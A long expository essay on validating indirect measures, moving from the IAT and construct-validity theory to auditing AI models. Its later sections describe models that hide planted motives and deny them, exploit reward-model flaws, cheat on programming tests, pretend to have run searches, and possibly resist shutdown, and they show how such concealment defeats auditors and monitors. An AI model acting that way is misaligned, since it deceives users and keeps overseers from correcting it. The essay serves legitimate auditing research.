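The correction is still useful for finding out whether the IAT measures anything that self-reports don't. *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* (Feraco, 2025) shows why with a simulation of 1,000 people. Each person had a single attitude that influenced their behaviour, and two imperfect tests measured it. When Feraco predicted behaviour from both tests, each had a statistically significant weight (.19 and .10), although neither measured anything the other didn't. The second test helped only because it cancelled out some of the error in the first. If adding a test improves predictions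 before the correction, that can be a good reason to use the test, but it isn't a good reason to believe that the test measures a second attitude.

One large study found that the IAT had no incremental validity. Before the 2008 US presidential election, 1,057 people took a race IAT and said how they would vote. Their scores correlated .17 with their choice between Barack Obama and John McCain. When the analysis included political orientation and self-reported racial attitudes, the IAT scores had a weight of zero in predicting that choice.

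### A joint test by supporters and critics

Supporters and critics of indirect measures have since run a study together, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026). Mitchell and Tetlock, who worked on the critical 2013 review, are co-authors. The study tested 2,114 white Americans with four indirect measures, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that recorded discrimination.

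Self-reports explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%. Both figures allow for measurement error, so actual scores would predict less. There was also some evidence that indirect measures predicted behaviour better for people who were less motivated to control their prejudice or less able to control their responses in general, which is consistent with the MODE model.

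Critics dispute even the 2.5%. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (Replication Index, 2025), Schimmack repeats his objection that the supposed implicit attitude may mostly reflect the IAT's format. He found that a model with a single attitude and some shared format effects also fitted the data very well.

Feraco reanalysed the same data using a model in which a general racial attitude underlies both the indirect measures and the self-reports. The predictive weight of the part specific to the indirect measures fell to .09 and was no longer statistically significant. This result isn't decisive, because a general attitude is hard to separate from its parts when there are only two, and the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. But self-reports predicted behaviour far better in this study, and the two analyses disagree only about whether the indirect measures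 add a little or nothing.

How well indirect scores predict behaviour may also depend on the measure. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four tests, using more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes. The best predictor was a version of the IAT that shows only one social group at a time. Kurdi and colleagues had found that the standard IAT was a better predictor than its variants, but they had grouped different variants together.

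### Whether changing the score changes behaviour

A score that correlates with behaviour can help predict it even if the score has nothing to do with the cause. A falling barometer predicts rain, but holding the needle up doesn't prevent it. Companies that try to reduce discrimination by lowering their employees' IAT scores need the score to reflect a cause of discrimination and their training to change that cause.

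*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, of procedures for changing indirect scores. Most of the procedures were brief and took place in a single session. Many shifted the scores, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but they generally changed behaviour only trivially. The changes in scores didn't account for the changes in behaviour that did occur.

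Some of the procedures may have changed how people did the task without changing their attitudes, as when Karpinski and Hilton's students memorised pairs such as "elderly" and "love". The associations may also have no influence on behaviour, or one too small to detect. If scores and behaviour correlate at .10 and the link is entirely causal, lowering scores by 0.3 standard deviations would change behaviour by only 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

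The finding removes the main reason for judging anti-bias training by IAT scores, though it doesn't prove that implicit attitudes have no effect. It also weakens one of Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek's comparisons. They cite a trial in which aspirin cut the share of doctors who had a heart attack from 2.16% to 1.27%, a correlation of only .035. The researchers assigned aspirin at random, so even a tiny correlation showed aspirin's effect, whereas the IAT correlations come from people who already differed in many ways.

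### Forecasting how a released model behaves

For an AI model, the equivalent outcome is how it behaves after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's forecasts with that behaviour. They took real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

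The researchers compared this simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. These are some of the results for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

| Kind of output | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Difficult prompts, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
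| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 3.9% → 6.7% |

Across three releases and nine kinds of content, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times, while the difficult prompts were right seven times, about as often as guessing would be.

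The simulated and real rates correlated at .91 (on a logarithmic scale), but even last year's figures would probably correlate highly with this year's, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A fairer test is incremental validity, meaning how much better the simulation predicts than the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better on average. It beat the forecast on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be.

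The simulation also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think they can fix.

The researchers were unusually open about their forecasting. They registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. Still, the results come from a company testing its own method on its own models with private data. Integrity tests also looked better in their publishers' studies than in other people's. In addition, the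 same grader judged both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in both, the forecast will seem accurate.

One advantage of the simulation is that models rarely recognise it as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conduct, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

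### Forecasts by outsiders

Auditors outside a company can't usually see its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They ranked five OpenAI models on each kind of misbehaviour, once by the WildChat results and once by real use. The two rankings correlated at .57 on average. This figure is closer than the .91 to what psychologists mean by predictive validity, because it compares models with one another.

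The method's errors were about 37 times larger on the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work. These are often the kinds an auditor most wants to forecast. Old chats contain few examples of a model working for hours with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 11 models from several developers on WildChat and on Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that stages scenes meant to bring out serious misconduct. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of .97), which is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or refusing too little, rather than on the rare and dangerous conduct it was designed to find. Agreement between the two tests also can't show that either predicts serious misconduct after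 release.

Companies collect plenty of other data on how people use their models, such as clicks and retention. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that these figures show whether a product meets the company's goals but don't validate claims about alignment.

### A study that would test measures of motives

The OpenAI studies predict behaviour from samples of similar behaviour. There is much less evidence that indirect measures of motives predict behaviour. One such measure is the set of contrastive documents that Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking. Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave, but the researchers had staged the conversations.

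In a better study, several developers would give each new model the same indirect test of a motive, such as reward-seeking, before release and deposit the scores with an outside body. They would also ask the model directly how it would behave, and record how often its predecessor had misbehaved. After release, graders who didn't know the scores would examine a random sample of real conversations and agents' activity logs. They would look for behaviour that the motive should produce, such as claiming that a failed task had succeeded, using a different grading method from the original test's.

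The researchers could then test whether the indirect test predicted behaviour better than the predecessor's record and the model's own answer did. They would need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .5, and about 85 for a correlation of .3. They would also need many conversations from each model, because misconduct that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only about ten times in a million.

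To find out whether the motive is a cause of false claims, a developer could train one copy of a model to score lower on the test and give another copy the same amount of unrelated training. Each copy would then handle a random share of ordinary, low-risk requests. If the scores differ but the rate of false claims doesn't, the training may have changed only how the model takes the test.

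## Validating a measure when the truth is unknown

A psychologist can't check a test of hidden hostility against how hostile people really are, because nobody would need the test if they could observe that directly. The psychologist has to compare the scores with other evidence of the hostility, such as a colleague's opinion or a second test, and that evidence needs checking too.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this circle with a test of "compulsive rigidity", in which patients see a figure made of dots and the tester notes whether they count the dots. A psychiatrist's ratings serve as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, explaining that he seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so it is arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's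 rating as the truth and judge the dot-counting against it.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a test against many predictions, none of which has to be the final standard. The psychologist writes down a theory, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, that links the attribute to observable things, and then tests how many of the links hold.

Their best example is an MMPI questionnaire scale that researchers developed using patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Researchers later found that high scores were more common among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Carelessness with a gun would be a poor definition of the trait, but when one interpretation of a scale correctly predicts such different things, a rival interpretation is less likely to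 do equally well.

Failed predictions are harder to interpret. The test may not measure the attribute, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. For example, a now discredited psychoanalytic theory linked paranoia to repressed homosexuality, and some testers believed that certain Rorschach answers were signs of repressed homosexuality. If paranoid patients didn't give those answers unusually often, either the signs or the theory could be wrong, and the result couldn't show which.

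When a test's scores don't match a theory's predictions, the test's defenders can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required anyone who then revises the theory to check the new version against fresh data. Defenders of the Rorschach needed such data when they stopped expecting its scores to agree with self-reports.

Even successful predictions rarely show how much of a score reflects the attribute being measured. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as separate from arithmetic knowledge, but scores on a creativity test correlate .40 with arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the reliable variance in the scores then comes from something other than creativity. If the scores also correlate .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, about 36% may come from creativity, though the test and the problem could share something irrelevant. Creativity's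 share is probably between 36% and 84%.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow this advice, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. Validation is difficult partly because psychological theories tend to be vague. If a theory predicts only that hostile people argue more and have fewer friends, a test of loneliness or bluntness would fit it almost as well as a test of hostility.

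### Comparing groups that should differ

Another approach is to check whether scores differ between groups that almost certainly differ in the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave compared church members with people who didn't go to church on a scale of attitudes towards the Church. If the two groups had scored the same, the scale's validity would have been in doubt. But perfect separation would also have been suspicious, since some people attend only to please their family and some believers stay at home.

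The IAT passed a check of this kind in 1998, when Japanese American and Korean American students took a test comparing the two groups. As expected, students tended to find it easier to pair their own group with pleasant words. But Korean American students presumably knew Korean names better, and familiarity could produce the same result.

A more demanding comparison uses several groups and several tests. In *Using Community Data to Test the Discriminate Validity of Ethnic/Racial Group IATs* (2010), people from three American ethnic or racial groups took one IAT about African Americans and another about Latinos. The groups differed as expected on each test, and the pattern of differences changed between tests. A general difference in speed between the groups can't easily explain that change, though familiarity still might.

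None of this validates an individual's score. Suppose two equally large groups differ by one standard deviation on average, but the differences between people within each group are pure noise. Scores would still correlate about .45 with group membership overall. A psychologist could report a successful comparison even though the test can't distinguish members of a group with stronger attitudes from those with weaker ones. To check whether it can, they would have to look for correlations within each group.

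### Changing the attitude

Psychologists can also try to change the attribute and see whether the score changes too. Cronbach and Meehl consider this more powerful than retesting people after a while, because the psychologist knows what happened between the tests.

The change can be as drastic as brain surgery. Stanley Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and concluded that the maze was the better measure of planning. His conclusion follows only if there is other evidence that the surgery damaged planning. Similarly, a researcher who tries to make people like a new brand of tea has to check that they now like it. Researchers usually check by asking them, but the indirect test was supposed to improve on self-report.

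A score may also change without any change in what the test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl cite the case of coaching, where a rise in a pupil's test score supports the test's validity if their schoolwork improves too. If only the score improves, the test is partly measuring skill at taking tests. Most brief procedures for changing IAT scores look more like this second case, since they barely affected behaviour.

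Finally, a test can respond to changes in an attribute even if the usual differences in scores have another cause. The earliest thermometers were open to the air, so they reacted to air pressure as well as heat. Warming the bulb would always move the liquid, but a difference between two days' readings might be due to a change in air pressure.

### Whether the attitude exists and causes the score

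*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that psychologists have focused too much on correlations. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Ice cream sales may correlate closely with sunburn, but they don't measure it, because sunshine causes both.

Rudolph and colleagues suggested that implicit self-esteem might not exist, given how poorly its measures agree with one another. If it doesn't exist, no test of it can be valid, however well the scores predict something else.

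The definition is lenient in one respect, because a test can meet it and still be useless for judging a person. Tall people are heavier partly because they are tall, so a bathroom scale would seem to qualify as a valid measure of height. Likewise, the IAT would be a valid measure of attitudes if attitudes had any effect on the scores, even if people's skill at switching tasks had a much larger effect.

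The definition doesn't remove the circularity either, because researchers still need evidence that the attribute exists and affects the score. But it changes what evidence they look for. Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying how the attribute affects the score. For the IAT, this favours experiments on what slows people down in the hard pairing over more correlations with questionnaires.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference test

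Doctors have the same problem with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that no single test can definitively diagnose. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* points to psychology's long experience with things nobody can observe directly, and proposes latent-class estimation. This method treats the true diagnosis as a hidden yes or no and estimates each test's error rates from how often the tests agree.

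The method needs at least three tests if there is only one population. Each test has two unknown properties. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Three tests therefore involve seven unknowns, including the share of people who have the condition. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight combinations of results, whose proportions must add up to 100%, so seven proportions are free to vary, matching the number of unknowns. Two tests would give only three free proportions for five unknowns.

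The method assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Among people who have the condition, someone missed by one test must be no more likely than anyone else to be missed by another, and the same goes for false alarms among people who don't have it.

Suppose 2,000 of a company's 10,000 employees have a secret grudge against it. Three tests each detect 80% of these people and wrongly flag 10% of the others:

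| Positive results | Employees with a grudge | Employees without a grudge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 8 | 1,032 |
| 2 | 768 | 216 | 984 |
| 1 | 192 | 1,944 | 2,136 |
| 0 | 16 | 5,832 | 5,848 |

The tester sees only the results that make up the last column. Because the tests in this example are equally accurate, a short calculation recovers the rest:

1. Each test is positive for 24% of employees. If the tests were unrelated, any two would both be positive for 5.76% (.24 × .24). The real figure is 13.6%, so the excess agreement, *c*, is .0784.
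2. The corresponding figure for all three tests together, *t*, is .1032 − 3 × .24 × .136 + 2 × .24³, or about .0329.
3. If π is the share of employees with a grudge, then (1 − 2π) ÷ √(π(1 − π)) = *t* ÷ *c*^1.5 = 1.5. Solving this gives π = .20.
4. The gap between the positive rates of employees with and without a grudge is √(*c* ÷ (π(1 − π))), or .70.
5. The sensitivity is .24 + .80 × .70 = .80, and the false-alarm rate is .24 − .20 × .70 = .10.

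The same results also fit a second solution, in which 80% of employees have a grudge and all three tests flag people without a grudge more often than people with one. The tester has to rule this out by assuming that the tests do better than guessing. The calculation also can't show what the hidden group has in common. It finds 2,000 people whom the tests tend to flag, and the tester decides to call their shared trait a grudge.

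### When tests share their mistakes

Now suppose that tests A and B are poor. They detect only 60% of people with a grudge and wrongly flag 20% of the others, and they always give the same result because both react to the same irrelevant habit, such as answering slowly. Test C is as good as before and makes its mistakes independently. Latent-class estimation would then give these results:

| | True value | Estimate |
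|---|---|---|
| Employees with a grudge | 20% | 28% |
| Sensitivity of A and B | 60% | 100% |
| Specificity of A and B | 80% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of C | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity of C | 90% | 82% |

The two bad tests look perfect because they always give the same result, and the good test looks bad because its results differ from theirs. With seven unknowns and only seven proportions, the estimates also reproduce the data exactly, so the tester sees no sign of the mistake.

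A fourth test makes it possible to check the model, because there are then 15 free proportions for nine unknowns and a wrong model may fail to fit. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined how well such checks work. They simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and analysed them as if all errors were independent. The estimated sensitivity of the two linked tests was too high by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and sometimes by about 40.

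Of the checks tried, the most sensitive detected a problem in 74% of the data sets, but it usually flagged the wrong tests. It flagged the linked pair in 12.1% of the data sets and the two unlinked tests in 64.9%. This happens because the method tends to treat the strongest agreement between tests as the truth and then fits the other tests poorly. The checks worked better when the unlinked tests were much more accurate than the linked ones.

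Testers therefore need reasons from outside the data to believe that errors are independent, and these reasons can be weak. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* assumed independence because its three typhoid tests had different targets. But two of the tests look for antibodies, so both might miss someone infected too recently to have made any.

Testing several populations helps in a different way. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* used three tests for a disease of sheep in four populations. This gives 28 free proportions from which to estimate ten unknowns, if each test's accuracy is the same in all four. But using several populations doesn't remove errors that the tests share.

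Indirect tests of attitudes are very likely to share errors, because many of them have similar formats. Attitudes also usually come in degrees, while the simple version of the method sorts everyone into two groups.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

Thermometers are an encouraging precedent because physicists once faced the same circular problem. To show that mercury expands evenly with temperature, they needed an independent way to measure temperature, but no reliable thermometer existed yet.

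In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people developed thermometers without already having a reliable one to check them against. They began with their sense of hot and cold, which was enough to show that liquid in a tube usually rose when things felt warmer. They could then use the tube to correct that sense. If someone puts one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but the tube gives one reading. Next, investigators looked for events that always seemed to happen at the same reading, such as ice melting, and used them as fixed points for a numerical scale.

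In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is correct, all thermometers of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. This gave physicists a good reason to prefer air thermometers until a theory of heat provided a better standard, though it didn't prove that they were right. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people start from an imperfect standard and use what they learn to correct it.

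Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to make a similar point in 1955, and thought intelligence tests had developed in the same way. Alfred Binet's test won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. Later, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what had misled the teachers.

Attitude tests have taken the first step that thermometers took, but few of the later ones. The IAT agrees fairly well with what people say about political candidates, much as early thermometers agreed with touch. But psychologists can't calibrate it against a person whose attitude is known to be exactly neutral, as thermometers were calibrated against melting ice. Indirect tests of race and self-esteem also agree with one another far less well than Regnault's thermometers did. A new measure deserves more trust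 than an old one when it predicts more accurately. In the joint study by supporters and critics of indirect tests, adding those tests to self-reports improved predictions of discrimination at most slightly. An IAT score is therefore a poor reason to tell someone that they are wrong about their own attitude.

### The same checks on AI models

An auditor can use all these methods on AI models, and some work better on models than on people. Training a model to have a known motive creates groups that really differ. Højmark and colleagues' contrastive documents change what a model believes while leaving the task the same. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity, as when they suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader. Such interventions come close to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for.

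Latent-class estimation is less suitable for comparing models, because there are too few independent ones. An auditor could instead use it on transcripts, with three monitors separately judging whether a model deceived the user in each of 10,000 conversations. But if two of the monitors are versions of the same language model, they will probably miss the same lies, and the method may then rate them above the third. A safer set might include a language model, a program that checks the activity log and a human reader.

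Improving a measure step by step is harder for AI models than for temperature, because the models keep changing. Ice melts at the same temperature however often physicists measure it, but developers replace their models every few months and may train new ones on the behaviour a test looks for.

### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, tried to judge how far such evidence can be trusted. They looked at 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control. Three of the researchers rated each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each of three questions:

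- **Construct validity.** Does the study measure the property it claims to measure?
- **Content validity.** Does it cover all the important parts of that property?
- **External validity.** Would the result hold outside the experiment?

A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more ratings of "reasonable" made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found against it. Anything less made it "weakly" plausible or implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean unlikely. The researchers then combined the studies of each property, and worked out how stricter or more lenient raters might have changed the results:

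| Property | Studies | Judgment | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
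| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing a wrong goal learned in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

(Some studies covered more than one property.)

The raters did not rate any study "reasonable" for external validity. The evidence on self-preservation shows why they were cautious. In one study, 16 models faced shutdown and could preserve their goals only through a harmful act. A model that chose it may have wanted to survive, or it may just have been solving the puzzle it was given.

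Uuk and colleagues left out criterion validity, the comparison with an established standard, because no such standard exists for these properties. They acknowledge that, for the same reason, their own scoring rules can't be validated. The rules are also generous in letting a study get "reasonable" for construct validity without showing agreement with any other measure, if it is too new for a comparison to be available and its authors admit this.

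The raters' agreement is hard to judge because nearly 79% of all ratings were "caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. All three gave the same rating in 60% of cases. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was only .24, while a statistic designed for such lopsided ratings gave .67.

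The raters may also have made some of the same mistakes. They first analysed the studies independently, then used lists of possible flaws written by AI models to refine their analyses. The AI models didn't assign scores, but if a list omitted a flaw or exaggerated one, it could have influenced all three raters in the same direction. Their agreement would then make the ratings look more accurate than they were, as with tests A and B.

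The judgment on situational awareness is out of date because it rests on models available up to mid-2025, some of which failed tests of whether they understood their own circumstances. Since then, GPT-5.2 has recognised nearly all records from traditional tests, and other models have changed their behaviour because they thought someone was grading them.

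## Testing audit methods on AI models with planted motives

Psychologists can get students to prefer one obscure Pokémon character to another, but they can't ethically give someone a lasting prejudice, teach them to deny it and see whether a test finds it. AI researchers can plant a motive in a copy of a model, train the copy to deny it and see whether an audit finds it. Because they know which motive they planted, they can count how often the audit succeeds.

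Researchers call such a copy a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. To make one, they choose a behaviour such as flattery and train the copy on conversations in which an assistant flatters people, or on documents describing such an assistant. They then check that the copy flatters people more than the original model does. For a harder test, they also train it to deny the behaviour. Auditors who don't know what the researchers planted then investigate the copy.

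### The blind exercise of 2025

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 a motive to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training by estimating how much people would like them. The variant's odd habits included putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which tries a newer audit method on the same exercise.

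Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the training worked:

1. The model read invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes whether or not it suited the dish.
2. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws. The researchers left out five, because a model that exploited those too had probably learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.
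3. The model learned to conceal the goal. This fitted the motive, because one of the invented flaws was that reward models gave extremely low scores to replies admitting that flawed training had affected the model.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and samples of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the goal despite extensive efforts.

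This suggests that access matters, but four teams is a small sample. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which they needed.

Later work with AI auditors helps with the second problem. A person who has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, but an AI agent can start afresh every time, so researchers can remove one tool and see how much worse the agent does. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were both key to success. A single agent found the goal in only 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings,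 the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate how well it would do on other models.

Another technique in the 2025 exercise needed no access to the model's weights. The auditor had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The concealment training had covered only the assistant, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". This happened in only 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a third-person description of the assistant. But when Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same motive in an open Llama model, both techniques almost always failed after concealment training. Something about how the original model learned to hide its motive may have made the motive unusually easy to detect.

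### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers made four copies of the model for each behaviour. Two learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an assistant had shown the behaviour. Both copies in each pair learned from rewritten answers to deny the behaviour, and one also learned from its original confessions, as examples of what to avoid.

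The second kind of concealment training worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any concealment training, copies trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and copies trained on documents to about 51%. After the second kind of training, these rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with each copy and write its standing instructions. The researchers tried 13 configurations, one with only these basic abilities and 12 with an additional tool. In each configuration, the agent investigated every copy 16 times. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. These are some of the results:

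| Auditor's additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of staged scenes from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

(These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original announcement in March 2026 gave about 37% for the basic auditor and over 50% for the best tools.)

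In text completion, the copy continues text outside the usual chat format. The helper model writes many varied prompts for a technique, runs them all and gives the results to the auditor. The techniques worked better than ordinary chat only with this help.

The best tool, text completion with a helper, helped mainly with copies trained on documents. On these copies, it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on copies trained on conversations. On the hardest group, copies trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool raised the basic auditor's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

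Part of this drop may come from how the researchers developed the tools. They refined the tools on 12 of the 56 copies, all from the groups with weaker concealment training. Tools adjusted to those copies would probably do worse on the others.

The success rates also measure only part of what an auditor needs to know. An audit counted as a success even if nine of the agent's ten guesses were wrong. Every copy had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none.

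### Why good evidence often failed to help

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but didn't make the auditor more successful. Honesty steering made the auditor less successful, which in human testing would be called negative incremental validity.

To build this tool, the researchers compared a model's internal activity for honest and dishonest responses. They could then add the difference to a copy's activity while it replied. For each question, the auditor saw the copy's normal reply beside the altered one.

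The altered copies often admitted to misconduct they had not learned. The auditor noticed that the two replies differed and investigated the admission as a clue. It could write only a fixed amount per investigation, so every false lead left less room for productive questions. Honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points on the copies that were easiest to audit.

Steering may make a model confess to a motive it doesn't have, much as the bogus pipeline may have led some students to overstate their prejudice. A confession under steering is useful only if models without the motive rarely make the same one. An auditor could apply the same steering to the original model, without the planted motive, and discard any confession that both models make.

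The records of Petri's staged scenes caused a similar problem. After reading summaries of them, the auditor questioned the copy about a third as often as without them. In half of these attempts, it used its questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which wasn't among the 14 planted behaviours. The summaries helped the auditor find undue deference to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 when it relied on its own questions.

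In other cases, the auditor hardly used the tool. It did not try text completion at all in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available. When it could supply the start of an answer, it often chose words that the copy would probably have written anyway. This helps explain why a helper model helped so much, since the auditor no longer had to think of good prompts or decide to keep trying.

The auditor sometimes misread the right evidence. One copy cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another copy grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The auditor read a direct description of this behaviour but called it sycophancy.

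Tests of a tool alone overestimate how much it helps an auditor. The judge in such a test already knows the model's behaviour, so can easily see when the tool's output is relevant to it. An auditor has to think of that behaviour among many possibilities. Clinicians had a related difficulty with the Rorschach test, which rarely improved their judgments even though some of its scores were valid.

Without special tools, the auditor rarely discovered the copies that gave Anthropic staff only positive feedback, because these copies treated everyone else normally. When the helper model had them write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. That clue led the auditor to compare how the copies treated staff of different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one copy and 14 of 16 on another.

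### Denying a behaviour and being unable to report it

Both the 2025 exercise and AuditBench are mainly about trained denial. For example, a user asked the Llama model with the planted reward-model motive why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before concealment training, it said that reward models preferred this. Afterwards, it called the habit "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

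The results are harder to interpret for the AuditBench copies that learned from conversations. They confessed in response to only 9% of prompts even before anyone trained them not to, so some of them may have had little ability to describe what they did. Their low confession rates after concealment training could reflect either that inability or denial.

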